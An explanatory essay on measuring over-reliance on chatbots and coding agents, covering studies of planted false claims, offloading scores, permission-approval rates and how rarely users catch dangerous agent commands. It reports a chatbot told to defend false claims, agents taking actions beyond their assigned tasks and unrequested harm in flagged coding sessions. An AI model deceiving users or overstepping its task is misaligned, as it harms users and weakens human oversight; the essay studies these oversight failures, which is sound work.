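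In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted false claims in a chatbot's replies to 77 people. One task, summarising a scientific article, had 11 false claims, and another, planning a trip to Copenhagen, had 20. The researchers told the chatbot to defend the false claims if anyone questioned them. Each participant's over-reliance score was the share of planted claims that remained in their final text.

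A participant could get a low score by writing a very short summary, which leaves little room for false claims, or a score of zero by discarding the whole reply without recognising any false claims in it. Separate counts of the false claims that people corrected, left out and kept would help distinguish these cases, as would a count of the true claims they removed. The researchers also told participants to use the chatbot and take the task seriously or risk lower pay, which may have discouraged them from disregarding its replies.

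In a third task, participants ranked items by their usefulness for survival. Liu and colleagues compared how each person did with the chatbot to how the same person did without it in a different scenario. They then rescaled the differences so that the least affected participant scored 0 and the most affected scored 1. The chatbot may therefore still have misled a participant who scored 0.

Some wrong claims can also do more harm than others. For example, a chatbot might summarise a patient's record in 20 claims and get three wrong: two dates, and a statement that the patient has no allergies. A doctor who corrects both dates but misses the allergy accepts one of the three wrong claims. A doctor who corrects only the allergy statement accepts two, and so looks twice as over-reliant despite catching the more dangerous error. As with reviewers A and B, the rate of accepting wrong claims has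 to be split by severity.

### Giving people right or wrong replies at random

As with switch rates, researchers can use an unaided group's answers in place of first judgements. Suppose they randomly assign people to receive a correct reply, an incorrect reply or no reply, and everyone answers a yes-or-no question.

| Group | Share who answer correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 60% |
| Right reply | 90% |
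| Wrong reply | 36% |

Of every 100 people, 40 would have been wrong unaided. The right reply corrected 30 of them, so RAIR is about 75%. Of the 60 who would have been right unaided, 36 still answered correctly after seeing the wrong reply, so RSR is about 60%. These estimates assume that a right reply never makes a correct answer wrong and that a wrong reply never makes an incorrect answer right.

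The second assumption can fail with chatbots. The first study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people often treated a reply as a starting point for working out what to do next, so even a wrong reply could be useful. In the second study, a large preregistered experiment, participants answered factual questions with two possible answers and saw prepared replies from a fictional model called Theta. Prepared replies ensure that everyone sees the same mistakes, but they remove the back-and-forth that Ibrahim and colleagues consider central to how people use chatbots.

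Random assignment gives better evidence than the other adaptations of whether wrong replies cause wrong decisions, but only for the errors that the researchers chose to write. It also needs a setting where nobody carries out decisions based on the wrong replies, as did the trials that gave doctors wrong advice from language models.

### Checking is different from catching

An organisation that doesn't know which replies were right can still record whether people open sources, ask again or test the result. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people searching for information with a chatbot over-relied on it even when they could check its claims. Opening more outside pages did not predict higher accuracy. Some people checked the chatbot's claims by asking the chatbot itself.

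Chat logs can also miss checks that people make elsewhere. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* found that when one of its Claude models produced a finished product, such as a document or a program, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning than in other conversations. But 129 people surveyed for Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work* said that checking usually meant comparing the work with something external. Someone who runs a program to see whether it works may leave no trace in the chat.

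*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined what resulted when programmers checked a coding agent's work. The researchers had 36 programmers complete six short tasks with the agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent fault, meaning one that the automatic tests did not reveal. The instructions warned that passing these tests did not guarantee correct code. The researchers obtained usable results for 71 silent faults.

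| What the programmer did | Silent faults |
|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required tests | 65 of 71 (92%) |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 (56%) |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 (49%) |
| Recognised the fault from that evidence | 30 (42%) |
| Fixed the fault, by any route | 28 (39%) |

In one task, the code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's charges. Running the supplied example again would not have revealed this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would. Programmers checked the code 92% of the time, more than twice the share of faults they fixed, so measuring only how often they checked would overstate their oversight. Their confidence was also a poor guide, because in 79% of the cases where they left a fault in the code, they rated their confidence that it met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

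Time was more informative. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. But fixing a fault takes time, so the difference does not show that slower reviewers are better at finding faults. The overall catch rate also depends heavily on the faults the researchers chose, since programmers fixed 75% in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest.

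Liu and colleagues looked for signs of over-reliance in mouse and keyboard records. In the trip-planning task, people with high over-reliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while those with low over-reliance did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text afterwards. They grouped the recorded behaviour into 154 clusters and based their interpretation mainly on 18, so these signs need testing on new people. Rapid copying may also be sensible if a chatbot is nearly always right.

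### The offloading score

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, measure how much work people hand over to an AI tool. Software records a person's screen, clicks and keystrokes and divides the work into steps. A language model then identifies the steps in which the AI helped and estimates how many steps an average user would have needed to do the same things alone. The score is

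offloading score = (m − n) / m

where n is the number of steps the person took and m is the estimated number without the tool. Suppose a developer finishes a task in 20 steps, four of them with AI help, and those four would have taken 24 steps by hand. The whole task would then have taken 16 + 24 = 40 steps, so the score is (40 − 20) / 40, or 0.5.

To test the score, Padmakumar and colleagues gave 40 freelance developers either one hour or four hours to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. Earlier research had found that people rely on tools more under time pressure. The average score was statistically significantly higher with one hour (0.451) than with four (0.308). The share of the final code that came from AI (15% versus 5%) and the developers' ratings of their mental workload did not differ significantly. But a simpler measure, the share of steps that involved AI, also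 differed significantly (16.4% versus 9.7%), so it is unclear how much the score gains from including an estimate of unaided work.

The score is the same whether the AI's work was right or wrong. Ten extra steps of the developer's own testing would count in both n and m, lowering the score in the example to 0.4, even if the tests could not reveal a fault. The score also compares against an average person's unaided work, so it may overstate how much effort an expert saved.

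Padmakumar and colleagues accept that judging whether reliance is appropriate requires measuring an outcome as well as reliance. They used ten questions to test how well developers understood their own applications. The correlation between offloading and understanding was −0.145, too weak to distinguish from zero with 40 people. It strengthened to −0.440 when the researchers left out a cluster of 11 developers who had offloaded a lot but still understood their applications well. Some of these developers had used AI to learn how to build unfamiliar features.

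Removing the people who least fit a pattern almost always makes it look stronger, so the second figure is weak support for the researchers' proposed threshold for over-reliance. The score may still be useful for noticing that a team has started handing over much more of its work to the AI. Whether that is a problem depends on how good the AI's output is and what the team needs to understand.

### Why a high approval rate is uninformative

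When an agent asks for permission to act, the approval rate is an agreement rate. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, five of them harmful, and a user approves 99.9%. The ten requests the user refused may include all five harmful ones or none of them.

| | Catches all five | Catches none | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless requests refused | 5 | 10 | 0 |
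| Approval rate | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Correct decisions | 99.95% | 99.85% | 99.95% |

Accuracy doesn't distinguish careful users from careless ones either. A user who refuses all five harmful requests, along with five harmless ones, is exactly as accurate as someone who approves everything without looking, because both make five errors. A perfect user would approve exactly 99.95% of the 10,000 requests. Only a higher approval rate would prove that something harmful got through, since the user would have refused fewer than five requests.

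Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably safe but takes the rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. The rate alone can't show this because it doesn't measure how many requests deserve refusal. If fewer than 3% do, users are refusing too many. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to say no, but a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command.

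A changing approval rate is just as hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than from growing trust. Users can also turn off permission requests. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, so the actions in those sessions don't count toward the approval rate. In August 2026, the company began replacing most requests with an automated safety check by default for many users, so approval rates from before and after that change cover different kinds of action.

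### Automatic approval and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions' experience did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

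That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't always mean that the user caught a harmful action. The most common reason for interrupting was to give Claude missing technical information or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who no longer see permission requests also have to interrupt to stop an action they would previously have refused. To know how well users monitor Claude, an organisation would have to find the harmful actions and count how many of them users stopped in time.

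Measuring reliance on agents could start with actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email to a customer. In a sample of nearly a million agent actions outside Claude Code, Anthropic's models classified only 0.8% as irreversible. At that rate, 10,000 actions would include about 80 irreversible ones, few enough for an expert to review by hand. Reviewing only those would miss harm from reversible actions that nobody notices in time to undo.

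### How often people catch harmful requests

Anthropic also tested users directly by planting a failure. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the request. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

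Because each tester saw one dangerous command, the group's catch rate is fairly precise, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 16%, but we can learn almost nothing about any one person from a single response. A user with a long-run catch rate of 13.6% would miss all five harmful requests in the example about half the time. The testers may also have been less careful than real users, because they worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk. Anthropic used the result to support its new default, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

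The announcement does not report how often testers refused safe commands. If they refused 3% of them, the same share that real users refuse of all requests, their d′ was about 0.8 and their criterion about 1.5. On that assumption, they were poor at telling dangerous commands from safe ones and very reluctant to refuse.

People did better in an experiment where unwanted actions were common. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks they had given it and seven went beyond those tasks. The 34 participants who were asked to approve each action refused 60% of the actions that went beyond the tasks and 6% of the necessary ones, for a d′ of about 1.8 and a criterion of about 0.7. The difference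 between the two experiments is in the direction that research on rare failures would predict, but they differ in too many other ways to show that rarity explains it.

The average again combines very different approval rates. Participants approved an unrequested public post about the user's travels 21% of the time and an unrequested call to the airport 88% of the time. Many people might welcome the call, so approving it is weak evidence of overtrust. An organisation that wants to measure overtrust should count harmful actions separately from merely unrequested ones.

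Asking people less often did not make them more careful. Another 35 participants first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They mostly chose to have the agent ask each time, and then approved 67% of the requests that went beyond the task, compared with 40% among those who were asked to approve every action. They saw 11 requests on average instead of 18, so fatigue is an unlikely explanation. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, which makes the comparison less certain.

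Users cannot recognise some harmful requests from what the agent shows them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. A low catch rate for such requests is a reason to change what the agent displays before blaming the user.

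Anthropic also looked at harm that got past users. It had a model grade Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, judging how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, and the users who chose each mode may have given Claude different work. They also exclude every harmful request from Claude that a user refused, so they can't be used to calculate a catch rate.
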